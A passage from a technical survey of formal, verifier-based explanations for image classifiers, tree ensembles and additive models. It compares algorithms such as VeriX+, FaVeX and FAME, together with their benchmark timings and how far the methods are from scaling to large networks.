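The lead never falls below 0.3, because a is always at least as large as b. The verifier can't prove this at first, because it bounds the two units separately. Its upper bound on b is a line that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 0.8 at x = 1, so it allows b = 0.4 at x = 0, where a can be 0. Those values would make the lead −0.1. Running the network at x = 0 gives a lead of 0.3, so this is not a real counterexample, and the verifier has to split.

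| Problem | Lower bound on the lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region, fixed ranges for a and b | −0.5 | Undecided |
| Whole region, straight-line bounds | −0.1 | Undecided |
| b inactive (x below 0.2) | 0.3 | Proved |
| b active (x at least 0.2) | 0.5 | Proved |

How much a split tightens the bounds depends on which ReLU is split. Splitting on a instead of b would leave a bound of −0.1 in both halves, unless the verifier also recomputed the range of b. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues use computes these ranges only once per query, before any split, and then picks the ReLU that it estimates will tighten the bounds most.

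A MILP solver given an exact encoding also relaxes the ReLUs and branches on them, but it solves a linear program at each step. Bound propagation takes less computation and runs well on graphics processors. De Palma and colleagues' verifier handles up to 2,000 subproblems at once. The worst-case running time is still exponential, so each query needs a time limit.

### Fewer queries, and cheaper ones

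VeriX runs the deletion algorithm with the Marabou verifier and a limit of 300 seconds per check. It starts with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least when deleted or inverted. An explanation took 175 seconds on average for MNIST and 854 seconds for traffic signs. Using a random pixel order instead increased the size of MNIST explanations from 181 pixels to 294, although they took slightly less time.

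VeriX+, the 2024 successor, tests pixels in batches. For a traffic sign with 1,024 pixels, it first checks whether 512 of them can all vary at once. If the verifier proves that they can, one check replaces 512. Otherwise, VeriX+ halves the batch and tries again. The whole image takes two checks if no pixel is needed and 1,535 if every pixel is. Batching produces the same explanation as testing the pixels one at a time in the same order.

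Wu and colleagues made two further changes in VeriX+. It compares the predicted class with its most likely rival first, much as the MaxSAT method for tree ensembles does. It also uses bound propagation to order the pixels. For each pixel, it computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel changed within the radius. It then tries to free the pixels one by one, starting with those that could lower the score least.

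The table shows averages for six networks, three fully connected (FC) and three convolutional (CNN). CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | VeriX | Batches and likeliest rival first | Bound-based order as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 187 pixels, 92 s | 187 pixels, 30 s | 180 pixels, 28 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 106 pixels, 439 s | 106 pixels, 46 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
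| Traffic signs, FC | 529 pixels, 615 s | 529 pixels, 234 s | 334 pixels, 150 s |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 569 pixels, 394 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 589 pixels, 438 s | 589 pixels, 292 s | 466 pixels, 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 665 pixels, 448 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |

The total speedup ranges from 1.8 times on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network to 10 times on the convolutional MNIST network. Wu and colleagues also tried QuickXplain. With the bound-based order, it removed less than one more pixel on average and took 13% to 33% longer.

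FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, tests features in batches only at the start. Once it reaches a single feature that the verifier cannot free, it tests the rest one by one, because the features that are easy to free come early in the order and later batches would mostly fail. Each batch query gets only a tenth of the normal time limit.

FaVeX also reuses splits from earlier queries, which tend to stay useful because consecutive queries often differ by one free feature. In the example above, the next query would start from the two cases "b inactive" and "b active" without first trying the whole region.

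FaVeX uses a similar shortcut to search for counterexamples. It starts from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous search and varies only the newly freed feature. It therefore explores only a small but promising part of the region.

De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by adding them one at a time, always with the same verifier. Both networks have two hidden layers, with 10 units per layer in one network and 50 in the other. Times are averages over 100 images.

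| Network and data | One at a time | Batches | With reused splits | With restricted search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs, MNIST | 183 s | 65 s | – | 26 s | 21 s |
| 20 ReLUs, traffic signs | 518 s | 345 s | – | 56 s | 26 s |
| 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 243 s | 146 s | – | 58 s | 48 s |
| 100 ReLUs, traffic signs | 688 s | 477 s | 275 s | 55 s | 30 s |
| 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 468 s | 198 s | 111 s | 25 s | 14 s |

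A dash means that the verifier passed the query to a MILP solver before any split, so there were no splits to reuse. The restricted search gave the largest speedup in four of the five rows, which suggests that finding counterexamples had taken up much of the time. Overall, FaVeX was 5 to 34 times faster than testing one feature at a time.

### From 20 ReLUs to 230,000

De Palma and colleagues also explained two convolutional networks, the three-layer CNN-3 and the seven-layer CNN-7. The table gives the average time for a standard explanation, in which every feature that the verifier cannot free stays fixed. The radius is in brackets, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

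| Network | ReLUs | Parameters | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 31,000 | 21 s (0.1) | Not tested |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 157,000 | 48 s (0.2) | 14 s (2/255) |
| CNN-3 | 24,600 | 218,000 | 45 min (0.25) | 2.5 h (8/255) |
| CNN-7 | 230,000 | 17.2 million | 4.0 h (0.25) | 7.1 h (16/255) |

The sizes are for 32 × 32 colour images. MNIST images are 28 × 28, so the MNIST version of CNN-7 should have about a quarter fewer ReLUs. The averages cover ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7. The radii also differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

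On both convolutional networks, the standard method found no counterexample for any pixel it kept, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, so it did not show that any of them is necessary. The CNN-7 explanations took up to seven hours to compute and contain, on average, 452 of the 784 MNIST pixels and 731 of the 1,024 CIFAR-10 pixels.

The standard method makes counterexamples hard to find because it fixes a pixel again whenever that pixel's query times out. Each new query therefore frees only one pixel beyond those already proved irrelevant, and a single pixel seldom changes the prediction of a robust network.

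De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a definition that depends on the verifier. It separates the features that the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. The undecided features stay free in later queries, which enlarges the region until the verifier finds counterexamples. The explanation consists of the features with a counterexample and the undecided ones.

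| Network and data | Standard: pixels, time | Verifier-relative: with counterexample + undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 248, 45 min | 160 + 94 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 461, 2.5 h | 210 + 252 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 452, 4.0 h | 207 + 249 | 1.2 h |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 731, 7.1 h | 467 + 266 | 1.8 h |

The new explanations are at most 3% larger than the standard ones. Some growth is expected because once a feature is undecided, any later proof must also cover changes to it.

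A counterexample under this definition proves less than one in an ordinary abductive explanation, since it may also change undecided pixels. For CNN-7 on MNIST, a counterexample for one pixel shows that the other 206 or so pixels with counterexamples cannot guarantee the prediction by themselves, but not that the full 457-pixel explanation would fail without that pixel. If the 207 pixels are sufficient, they form a subset-minimal explanation, but the verifier could not determine whether they are.

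FaVeX also saves much less time on these networks. Under the new definition, testing pixels one at a time took 2.2 hours for CNN-7 on MNIST and 1.9 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.2 and 1.8 hours for FaVeX. Pure batching was slower than testing one at a time on both datasets, because the explanations keep most of the pixels and so most batches fail. Reusing splits hardly helped, probably because a split that is useful for one query is less likely to help the next when there are so many ReLUs.

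De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-3 with the same certified training method that makes CNN-7 easier to verify. They trained for robustness within a radius of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and the explanations use larger radii, up to eight times the training radius on CIFAR-10. The results are weak evidence about ordinary networks of this size, which they did not test.

### Freeing pixels with bounds alone

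These methods spend most of their time on queries that need branching. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids branching in its main method and relies on bound propagation. One pass gives an upper bound on how much each pixel can raise each rival class's score relative to the predicted class. A set of pixels can vary at the same time if, for every rival, their bounds add up to no more than the amount by which that rival trails when no pixel changes.

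Choosing the largest such set is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard with three or more classes, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It repeatedly picks the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
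| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which leaves a budget of 5 for the first rival and 9 for the second. Feature 2 stays fixed because freeing it would use up 7 of the first rival's budget, which is more than the 5 left.

The bounds are loose if every pixel may change at once, so FAME computes them assuming that only a limited number of pixels change. It frees a batch no larger than that limit, then recomputes the bounds with those pixels free. When no batch is left, it tests the remaining pixels individually, again using only the bounds. The batches need no feature order, but the individual tests and the optional final run of VeriX+ do follow one, although Boumazouza and colleagues present the method as not needing it.

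Their main benchmark uses four of the networks from the VeriX+ paper and a laptop with an M2 Pro processor.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, FC | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
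| Traffic signs, CNN | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

With bounds alone, FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, by a factor of up to 25. The claim that its explanations are consistently smaller does not hold for the fully connected traffic-sign network. The MNIST comparison is also doubtful, because the original VeriX+ paper reports average explanation sizes of 180 and 101 pixels for the same networks at the same radius, both smaller than FAME's.

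FAME calls its result an "abstract minimal explanation", meaning that its bounds cannot free any remaining pixel individually. A more precise verifier might free more, and no counterexample shows that a kept pixel is necessary. The difference was small on these four networks. The final run of VeriX+, which does branch, removed about nine pixels on the convolutional MNIST network and less than one on the others. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it ran for about 130 seconds and removed nothing.

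The four networks used to test FAME are tiny, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe it as the first method to scale to large networks while reducing explanation size. The fully connected networks have 20 ReLUs each. The convolutional ones also have 20 each according to their published architectures, which show no activation after the convolutions. Even if every convolution output had a ReLU, the MNIST network would have only 840.

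The one larger test is on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with residual connections (shortcuts that skip layers). Judging by its layer dimensions, it has roughly 4,000 to 6,000 ReLUs. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on an A100 data-centre GPU, with a radius of 2/255. Computing the bounds once freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels, while recomputing them over repeated rounds freed 476. However, the paper also reports 241 freed pixels for the complete method, which includes those rounds and so should free at least as many. The explanation therefore has either about 548 or about 783 pixels.

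FaVeX needed 19 minutes for CNN-3 on the same data. CNN-3 has at least four times as many ReLUs and the radius was four times as large, although certified training made the network easier to handle. Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unclear which would handle a given network better. FAME is more attractive for someone who needs a guaranteed explanation of a small image classifier within seconds and can accept some unnecessary pixels.

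### Building the network for explanation

The remaining way to reduce the cost is to restrict the architecture. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

With two classes, a neural additive model predicts the positive class if its score is at least zero. No feature affects another's contribution, so the worst case for a set of free features is the sum of their individual worst cases. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this to find a smallest explanation, which is normally much harder to find than a subset-minimal one.

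Suppose the score is 1.0 and that four features can lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 within the radius. Freeing the two weakest features lowers the score by at most 0.5, but freeing a third could lower it by as much as 1.1 and change the class. The smallest explanation therefore has two features. The ordinary deletion algorithm could free the strongest feature first and then be unable to free any other. It would return the three weaker features, which are also a subset-minimal explanation.

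The algorithm first ranks the features. For each small network, a verifier repeatedly halves the range containing the lowest possible output, until the ranges for different features no longer overlap. A binary search through the ranking then finds how many features can be free. With 30 features, this search takes about five checks of the whole model, compared with 30 for the deletion algorithm.

Only the number of whole-model checks is logarithmic. The ranking still needs several queries for every feature, although these involve much smaller networks and can run in parallel. Bassan and colleagues compared the method with the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets, using the same verifier throughout.

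| Data | New method | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method was up to 18 times faster on the first two datasets. On the home-loan data it was slower than both alternatives, but its explanations were much shorter, which may justify a few extra minutes.

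People usually interpret an additive model by plotting each small network's output, but a plot doesn't replace a verifier because the sampled points can miss a narrow dip in a feature's output. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the time fell to between 5 and 7 seconds, but only 31% of the explanations for the credit data and 25% of those for the home-loan data passed a later check for sufficiency.

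An additive model cannot represent interactions between features, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Like a rule ensemble, it also has to be the model that makes the predictions, not a substitute trained to explain them.

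## The extra cost of smallest, complete and most general explanations

The times in the earlier sections are mostly for one subset-minimal explanation, which the deletion algorithm finds with one check per feature. A user may instead want the shortest explanation, a complete list of explanations, or the explanation that applies to the most other inputs. The number of checks needed for these has no comparable limit. For tree ensembles, where the evidence is best, some runs take only a few seconds longer and others do not finish.

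### Finding the smallest abductive explanation

In the three-tree Iris forest from the section on encodings, all three trees vote versicolor for a flower with sepal length 5.0, sepal width 2.5, petal length 4.0 and petal width 1.6. Two votes are enough to guarantee the prediction. Fixing petal width guarantees tree 3's vote, so an explanation has to guarantee one more. Adding petal length guarantees tree 2's vote, and adding both sepal measurements instead guarantees tree 1's. The two abductive explanations are therefore {petal length, petal width} and {sepal length, sepal width, petal width}. Petal width is in both because a width of 0.75 or less makes trees 2 and 3 vote setosa.

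Both explanations are subset-minimal, but one has three features and the other has two. If the deletion algorithm tests petal length before the sepal measurements, it frees petal length and returns the longer explanation.

The usual way to find the smallest explanation is the implicit hitting-set loop. The same method lists the explanations of decision lists, but here it stops at the first sufficient proposal. Each proposal is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far. If the proposal is insufficient, the program adds the other features one at a time, keeping each only if the set remains insufficient. The features left out form a new contrastive explanation, and the loop repeats.

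For the flower, the loop can run as follows. A three-way tie goes to setosa, the first class in the list.

| Proposed set | Is it sufficient? | New contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | {petal width} |
| {petal width} | No | {sepal width, petal length} |
| {sepal width, petal width} | No | {sepal length, petal length} |
| {petal length, petal width} | Yes | None needed |

The first sufficient proposal is always a smallest explanation, because any sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every recorded contrastive explanation, and no set smaller than the proposal does. In this run, the loop makes 13 sufficiency checks, compared with four for the deletion algorithm. It also solves a small optimization problem in each round.

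*Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets (2016)* describes the general method, which computes hitting sets on demand without first listing everything they have to hit. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted it to machine-learning models in 2018.

If some features are less desirable to include than others, the loop can weight them more heavily and propose the hitting set with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest one. Suppose petal length has weight 5 and every other measurement has weight 1. The two-feature explanation then has a total weight of 6 and the three-feature one has a total weight of 3, so the longer explanation is better.

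The number of rounds can grow exponentially, and finding the smallest explanation can be hard even when each check is easy. For example, a model might predict 1 if all the features in at least one of several groups equal 1. If every feature in an input is 0, the model predicts 0, and a set of features is sufficient to explain this if it contains at least one from each group. That is easy to check, but finding the smallest such set is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* uses a similar conversion to prove that finding an explanation with at most k features is hard.

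The loop can also run out of time and leave the user with no explanation, because every proposal before the last one is insufficient. It therefore makes sense to run the deletion algorithm first. The loop's partial results still give a lower bound on the number of features an explanation needs. After two rounds on the flower, the loop has found two contrastive explanations with no feature in common, so every abductive explanation needs at least two features. If the deletion algorithm has already returned {petal length, petal width}, that explanation is a smallest one and the search can stop.

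Izza and colleagues describe this loop for tree ensembles, but the only smallest explanations they time are contrastive. The slowdown for abductive explanations could be much larger. On one of the small ReLU networks in the 2019 benchmark, a smallest abductive explanation took 48 times as long to compute as a subset-minimal one.

A near-optimal explanation may be good enough. Bounia (2025), in *Using Submodular Optimization to Approximate Minimum-Size Abductive Path Explanations for Tree-Based Models*, proposes an approximation for cases where exact SAT-based methods require too much computation, and reports explanations close to the minimum size. A simpler option is to run the deletion algorithm with several feature orders and keep the shortest result, but this doesn't guarantee how close it is to the minimum.

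### Smallest contrastive explanations

A solver can find a smallest contrastive explanation without the loop. For each rival class, it minimises the number of features that must change for the rival to beat the predicted class. The smallest result over all rivals is the answer. The program can also require each new result to be smaller than the best so far, which rules out some rivals early.

Izza and colleagues compared these explanations with ordinary, subset-minimal ones. The table gives averages.

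| Ensemble | Time, ordinary | Time, smallest | Features, ordinary | Features, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, majority vote | 0.31 s | 1.55 s | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| Forest, weighted vote | 3.51 s | 18.10 s | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| Boosted trees | 1.30 s | 4.30 s | 1.88 | 1.52 |

The average slowdown is about fivefold for both kinds of forest and threefold for boosted trees. The median time for boosted trees rose more steeply, from 0.40 to 2.62 seconds, so the slowdown on a typical input can be larger than the average.

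The paper tells practitioners to expect explanations that are 40–50% shorter. That is right for the forests, but the reduction for boosted trees is only 19%. In 82.6% of the boosted-tree cases, the ordinary explanation was already as short as possible, and the extra time only confirmed this.

The benefit comes mostly from shortening long explanations. For boosted trees, the share of explanations with five or more features fell from 7.5% to 0.7%. For weighted-vote forests, 6.3% of ordinary explanations had at least ten features, and none of the smallest ones did. On the karhunen data, the average fell from 8.14 features to 1.46, so the average explanation became one or two specific changes rather than a list that few people would read.

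Some cases also slowed down far more than the average. On the spectf and wpbc datasets, weighted-vote forests took nearly 100 times as long. Both datasets have only two classes, so the number of rival classes can't be the cause. More likely, the extra time goes to proving that no smaller explanation exists. The wpbc data has 33 features, so to prove that three changes are the minimum, the solver has to rule out all 528 pairs of features, though it doesn't check them one by one.

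A user can avoid much of this extra computation by first finding an ordinary contrastive explanation. If it has only one feature, it is already the smallest possible. Searching for a smallest explanation is worthwhile mainly when the first one is long.

The choice of solver also affects performance. OR-Tools, Google's optimization toolkit, was faster than the MaxSAT solver RC2 on nearly all the boosted-tree datasets, and several RC2 runs came close to the 600-second limit. On weighted-vote forests, the two solvers performed similarly on small models, but OR-Tools did better on larger ones with several classes.

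This reverses the usual advantage of MaxSAT on tree ensembles, probably because the objective now counts changed features instead of using the leaf scores as weights. The comparison of scores therefore becomes a hard constraint, which RC2 needs encoded as clauses, whereas OR-Tools can handle the weighted sum directly. Khouna and colleagues also found that constraint programming beat MaxSAT overall on a similar problem. Izza and colleagues still recommend RC2 for ordinary explanations. In their preliminary tests, SMT did not scale for smallest contrastive explanations.

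### Listing every explanation

Even a simple forest can have too many explanations to list. Suppose a forest has 20 trees, each of which tests a different yes-or-no feature and votes 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and class 1 wins ties. If all 20 answers are "yes", the smallest sets of features that guarantee class 1 are those with ten features, so there are 184,756 abductive explanations. There are also 167,960 contrastive explanations, because changing any 11 answers is enough to flip the prediction. With 40 trees, there are about 138 billion abductive explanations, and listing them at one per millisecond would take more than four years.

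Sometimes only one of the two lists is long. With 20 separate groups of two features each and an input of all zeros, the earlier model with groups of features has only 20 contrastive explanations, one per group. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 abductive ones, because each abductive explanation contains one feature from every group. By duality, the short list has all the information in the long one. A user who wants complete information should therefore check whether the contrastive list is manageable before asking for all the abductive explanations.

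The best timing evidence for producing complete lists of explanations comes from a narrower task. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every way to change a boosted-tree prediction by altering as few features as possible. This means finding all the smallest contrastive explanations and, for each, every combination of new values that changes the prediction. The list is finite because the trees' thresholds divide each feature into finitely many intervals.

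A single abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds on average, whereas the full list took 51.9 seconds. That second average counts the 428 of 3,755 runs that reached the 300-second limit as 300 seconds each, so the true average must be higher. The median for the full list was only 2.2 seconds. The runs that finished averaged about 20 seconds, and the timeouts account for about two thirds of the measured total.

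The finished lists had a median of 19 entries, but the longest had 17,697. A list can grow this long even when few features change. If two features have to change and each has 100 suitable intervals, the list can have up to 10,000 entries, all describing changes to the same two features. Merging entries afterwards would make the list easier to read but wouldn't reduce the time the solver takes to find them.

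Someone who only wants advice on how to change a decision can use a counterfactual explanation, which is faster to compute. For the same boosted trees, counterfactual explanations of the kind described in the section on small ReLU networks took 2.1 seconds on average, with a median of 0.5 seconds, and every run finished. On average, 58.3% of the features could take any value, compared with 17.4% for the neural networks.

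### Widening values to ranges

An explanation that gives exact values can also be too narrow. For example, "petal length is 4.0 and petal width is 1.6" does not obviously apply to a flower with a petal width of 1.5. *Delivering Inflated Explanations (2023)* replaces the exact values with ranges that still guarantee the prediction, and tests the method on random forests.

For the flower above, the proof already covers more than the exact values, because every petal width from 1.55 to 1.65 follows the same paths through the trees. The range can also extend down to 0.75 without changing the votes of trees 2 and 3. The widened explanation is

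petal length ≤ 4.75 and 0.75 < petal width ≤ 1.65.

Ranges also make contrastive explanations more informative. An ordinary one shows only that changing the petal width could alter the prediction, while one with ranges shows that the width must fall to 0.75 or less.

One way to find such ranges is to start with an ordinary abductive explanation and widen its features one at a time, with a solver query after each step. If a range is too wide, every wider one is too, so binary search can find each end. The karhunen majority-vote forest, for example, has about 48 thresholds per feature, so each end takes about five queries. An average explanation has 35 features, each with two ends, so widening them all takes about 350 queries, or 15 seconds at the average query time in the earlier benchmark, compared with 2.78 seconds for the original explanation. This estimate is rough because queries about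 ranges may be harder or easier than the ones behind that average.

The result depends on the starting point. Both explanations for the flower allow the same range of petal widths, but they cover very different shares of the input space.

| Widened explanation | Share of the input space |
|---|---|
| Petal length ≤ 4.75, petal width 0.75–1.65 | 24% |
| Sepal length ≤ 5.55, sepal width ≤ 2.75, petal width 0.75–1.65 | 4% |

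These shares use the smallest and largest values in the Iris data as the limits of each feature. Neither explanation can be widened further, but the first covers about six times as much space.

*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) looks for the explanation with the largest share. It uses another hitting-set loop, but with ranges instead of features. One solver proposes the largest region that contains the input and avoids all the counterexamples found so far. A second solver, which has the encoding of the trees, searches that region for an input with a different prediction. If it finds one, the program reduces it to a contrastive explanation with ranges, and later proposals must exclude that combination of ranges. The loop starts with the whole input space and stops at the first region without a counterexample, which is the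 most general explanation.

The size of a region is the product of the fractions of each feature's range that it covers. Solvers for this kind of problem maximise sums, so the method takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum. The proposal step has two SAT encodings and one integer linear program.

This step has many more options than computing an ordinary explanation, in which each feature is either fixed or free. In the small forest, petal width has four intervals, and six ranges contain the value 1.6. A feature with 100 intervals can have up to 2,550 ranges that contain a given value. The program can save some rounds by finding all the one-feature contrastive explanations before the loop starts. Izza and colleagues (2025) report that computing most general explanations is feasible in practice.

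The most general explanation need not be the shortest. An explanation that restricts one feature to 10% of its range covers less than one that restricts two features to 50% each, which covers 25%. Which explanation is most general also depends on how the user measures coverage. The paper offers a second measure, based on the share of training examples that fall within the range the explanation allows for each feature. This measure also multiplies the shares for each feature, so it ignores correlations between features. Petal length and petal width, for example, tend to increase together, so the product can be far from the share of flowers the explanation actually covers.

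### Which explanation to request

| Model | Reasonable requests | Requests that need a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote forest with 100 trees and up to about 60 features | One explanation of either kind, a smallest contrastive explanation, widened ranges | Smallest abductive explanation, most general explanation, complete lists |
| Boosted trees or weighted-vote forest with 50 trees per class and up to about 60 features | One explanation of either kind, a counterfactual explanation | Widened ranges, all smallest explanations, most general explanation, complete lists |
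| Boosted trees with 10,000 or more distinct paths and hundreds of features | One ordinary explanation, if minutes or hours are acceptable | Everything else |

For a tabular model, a good default is to compute one ordinary explanation and then spend any remaining time improving it. If the explanation is too long, it makes sense to try other feature orders before starting the hitting-set loop. If it is too specific, widening its ranges makes it more general. Both improvements can stop at any point and still leave a valid explanation.

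For the MNIST ensembles, an ordinary abductive explanation with exact scores takes at least 48 minutes on average, so a search that needs many more checks is unrealistic. A smallest contrastive explanation might be more manageable because ten classes require only nine optimizations, but each would cover 784 pixels and thousands of paths. For models of this size, reducing the number of trees or features before training is a safer way to get short explanations.

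## How far the trend is from practical and frontier models

Between 2019 and 2026, the largest neural network with a published formal explanation grew from 20 ReLUs to about 230,000. At that rate, formal explanation would reach VGG-16, a standard image classifier with about 13.6 million ReLUs, in about three more years. But the later explanations carry a weaker guarantee, so a forecast has to account for how much of the growth came from answering easier questions rather than from faster methods.

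### The same boosted trees after four years

Boosted trees allow the cleanest comparison. In 2022, Ignatiev and colleagues averaged 3.183 seconds per abductive explanation with MaxSAT across 21 tabular datasets. For the 2026 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues reused the same models, encoding and solver, and the average fell to 1.529 seconds.

The 2022 experiment used 3,665 inputs and the 2026 experiment used 3,755. Both took up to 200 inputs per dataset, but the 2022 results cover only 110 for pendigits, which has nearly 11,000 rows. Another 90 pendigits inputs would account for the whole difference. At the 2022 pendigits average of 3.99 seconds, they would raise that year's overall average only from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds, so the speedup on matching inputs is about 2.1.

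The 2022 times come from a laptop with a dual-core 2.3 GHz Intel i5, and the 2026 times from one with an Apple M1 Pro, whose cores are roughly twice as fast on general benchmarks. The 2026 times also exclude the time spent building the encoding. The newer processor could account for the whole speedup, so the comparison is not evidence of a better algorithm.

Doubling the computer's speed also does little to increase the size of model that can be explained. Judging by how steeply running time rose with the number of trees in the MNIST models of Hu and colleagues, it would allow at most about 50% more trees in the same time. The larger gains since 2022 either concern contrastive explanations or come from rounding the leaf scores, in which case the guarantee covers the rounded model instead of the original.

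### Four orders of magnitude more ReLUs

For ReLU networks, the guarantee and the training changed along with the size.

| Network | ReLUs | Values a freed feature can take | Is every kept feature proved necessary? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit pairs, 2019 | 20 | Any | Yes | Ordinary |
| Tabular data, 2026 | 24 | Any | Yes | Ordinary |
| Images, two layers of 50, 2026 | 100 | Within a radius | Only if no query times out | Ordinary, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero |
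| CNN-7, 2026 | 230,000 | Within a radius | No | Designed to help the verifier |

Under the original guarantee, network size grew from 20 to 24 hidden units in seven years, a factor of 1.2. This understates what MILP can do, because the 24-unit experiment did not test for an upper limit. Still, nearly all of the growth by four orders of magnitude is in local explanations.

Local explanations have also become faster to compute for a fixed question, but the query-saving methods of De Palma and colleagues helped far less on CNN-7 than on networks with 20 or 100 ReLUs.

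### What counts as practical and frontier scale

The default settings of common libraries give a rough idea of the practical size of tree ensembles. Many users change these settings, so a deployed model can be smaller or much larger.

| Library and task | Default size | Most leaves | Compared with the boosted-tree benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, two classes | 100 trees with up to 31 leaves | 3,100 | Within the range tested on tabular data |
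| XGBoost, two classes | 100 trees of depth up to 6 | 6,400 | Above the tabular range, below the MNIST models |
| XGBoost, ten classes | 100 trees per class of depth up to 6 | 64,000 | Potentially far above every tested model |
| CatBoost, two classes | 1,000 trees of depth 6 | 64,000 | Potentially far above every tested model |

XGBoost's default settings also match the upper end of the range that Izza and colleagues recommend for their methods. A two-class model with these settings and a few dozen features should usually be explainable in seconds or minutes. A ten-class model with the same settings could have more than four times as many paths as the largest MNIST model, which took over an hour to explain with exact scores. A default scikit-learn forest can be even larger, because its trees have no depth limit and a single tree can have thousands of leaves.

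VGG-16, a network from 2014, is a reasonable standard for image classification. It has 138 million parameters, 8 times as many as CNN-7, and about 59 times as many ReLUs. Its input is 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 224 × 224 image. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. Both models are outside the demonstrated range, although neither is large by current standards.

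Leading AI companies often don't disclose the size of their models, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually do. Moonshot's specification for Kimi K2, released in 2025, lists 1 trillion parameters, about 58,000 times as many as CNN-7. The model uses about 32 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). Newer frontier models may be larger.

### The networks that verifiers attempt

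An explanation needs many verifier queries, so it helps to know how large a network a verifier can handle in one query. VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which verifiers try to prove or refute properties of given networks within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 on 3,618 queries. The table shows some of the 2026 networks.

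| Networks | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Image generators, some of them transformers | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

VGG-16 has the most parameters of any network in the 2026 competition, and it was already in the 2025 one. Its inclusion doesn't mean the tools can verify it, since a tool loses no points for running out of time. Its 18 queries vary in difficulty, from those that let a single pixel change to those that let the whole image change. Their time limits add up to six hours, or 20 minutes per query on average. An explanation that took one 20-minute query for each of the 50,176 pixels would take 1.9 years.

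The image generators are another example of how parameter count can be misleading. They have up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers vary: a distance and four noise values that control the scene. A verifier can divide five ranges into small pieces and check each one, but thousands of pixels would produce far too many pieces to check.

The vision transformers are tiny by comparison. A transformer uses attention, in which each part of the input affects how the network processes the others, and nearly all current language models are transformers. The α,β-CROWN verifier team proposed this benchmark and made its networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The networks have two or three layers, split each image into 4 or 16 patches, and classify only 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark allows each colour value to change by only one level out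 of 255.

The sentence classifier is a small ReLU network with 30 inputs, not a language model. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, a 2021 paper by La Malfa and colleagues, describes a method for explaining text classifiers. The method finds a smallest set of words that guarantees a classification, such as "positive review", even if the numerical vectors for the other words vary within a bounded region. La Malfa and colleagues tested it on texts of up to 100 words. The main explanation benchmarks from 2026 cover trees, rules and neural networks for images or tables, not models that generate text.

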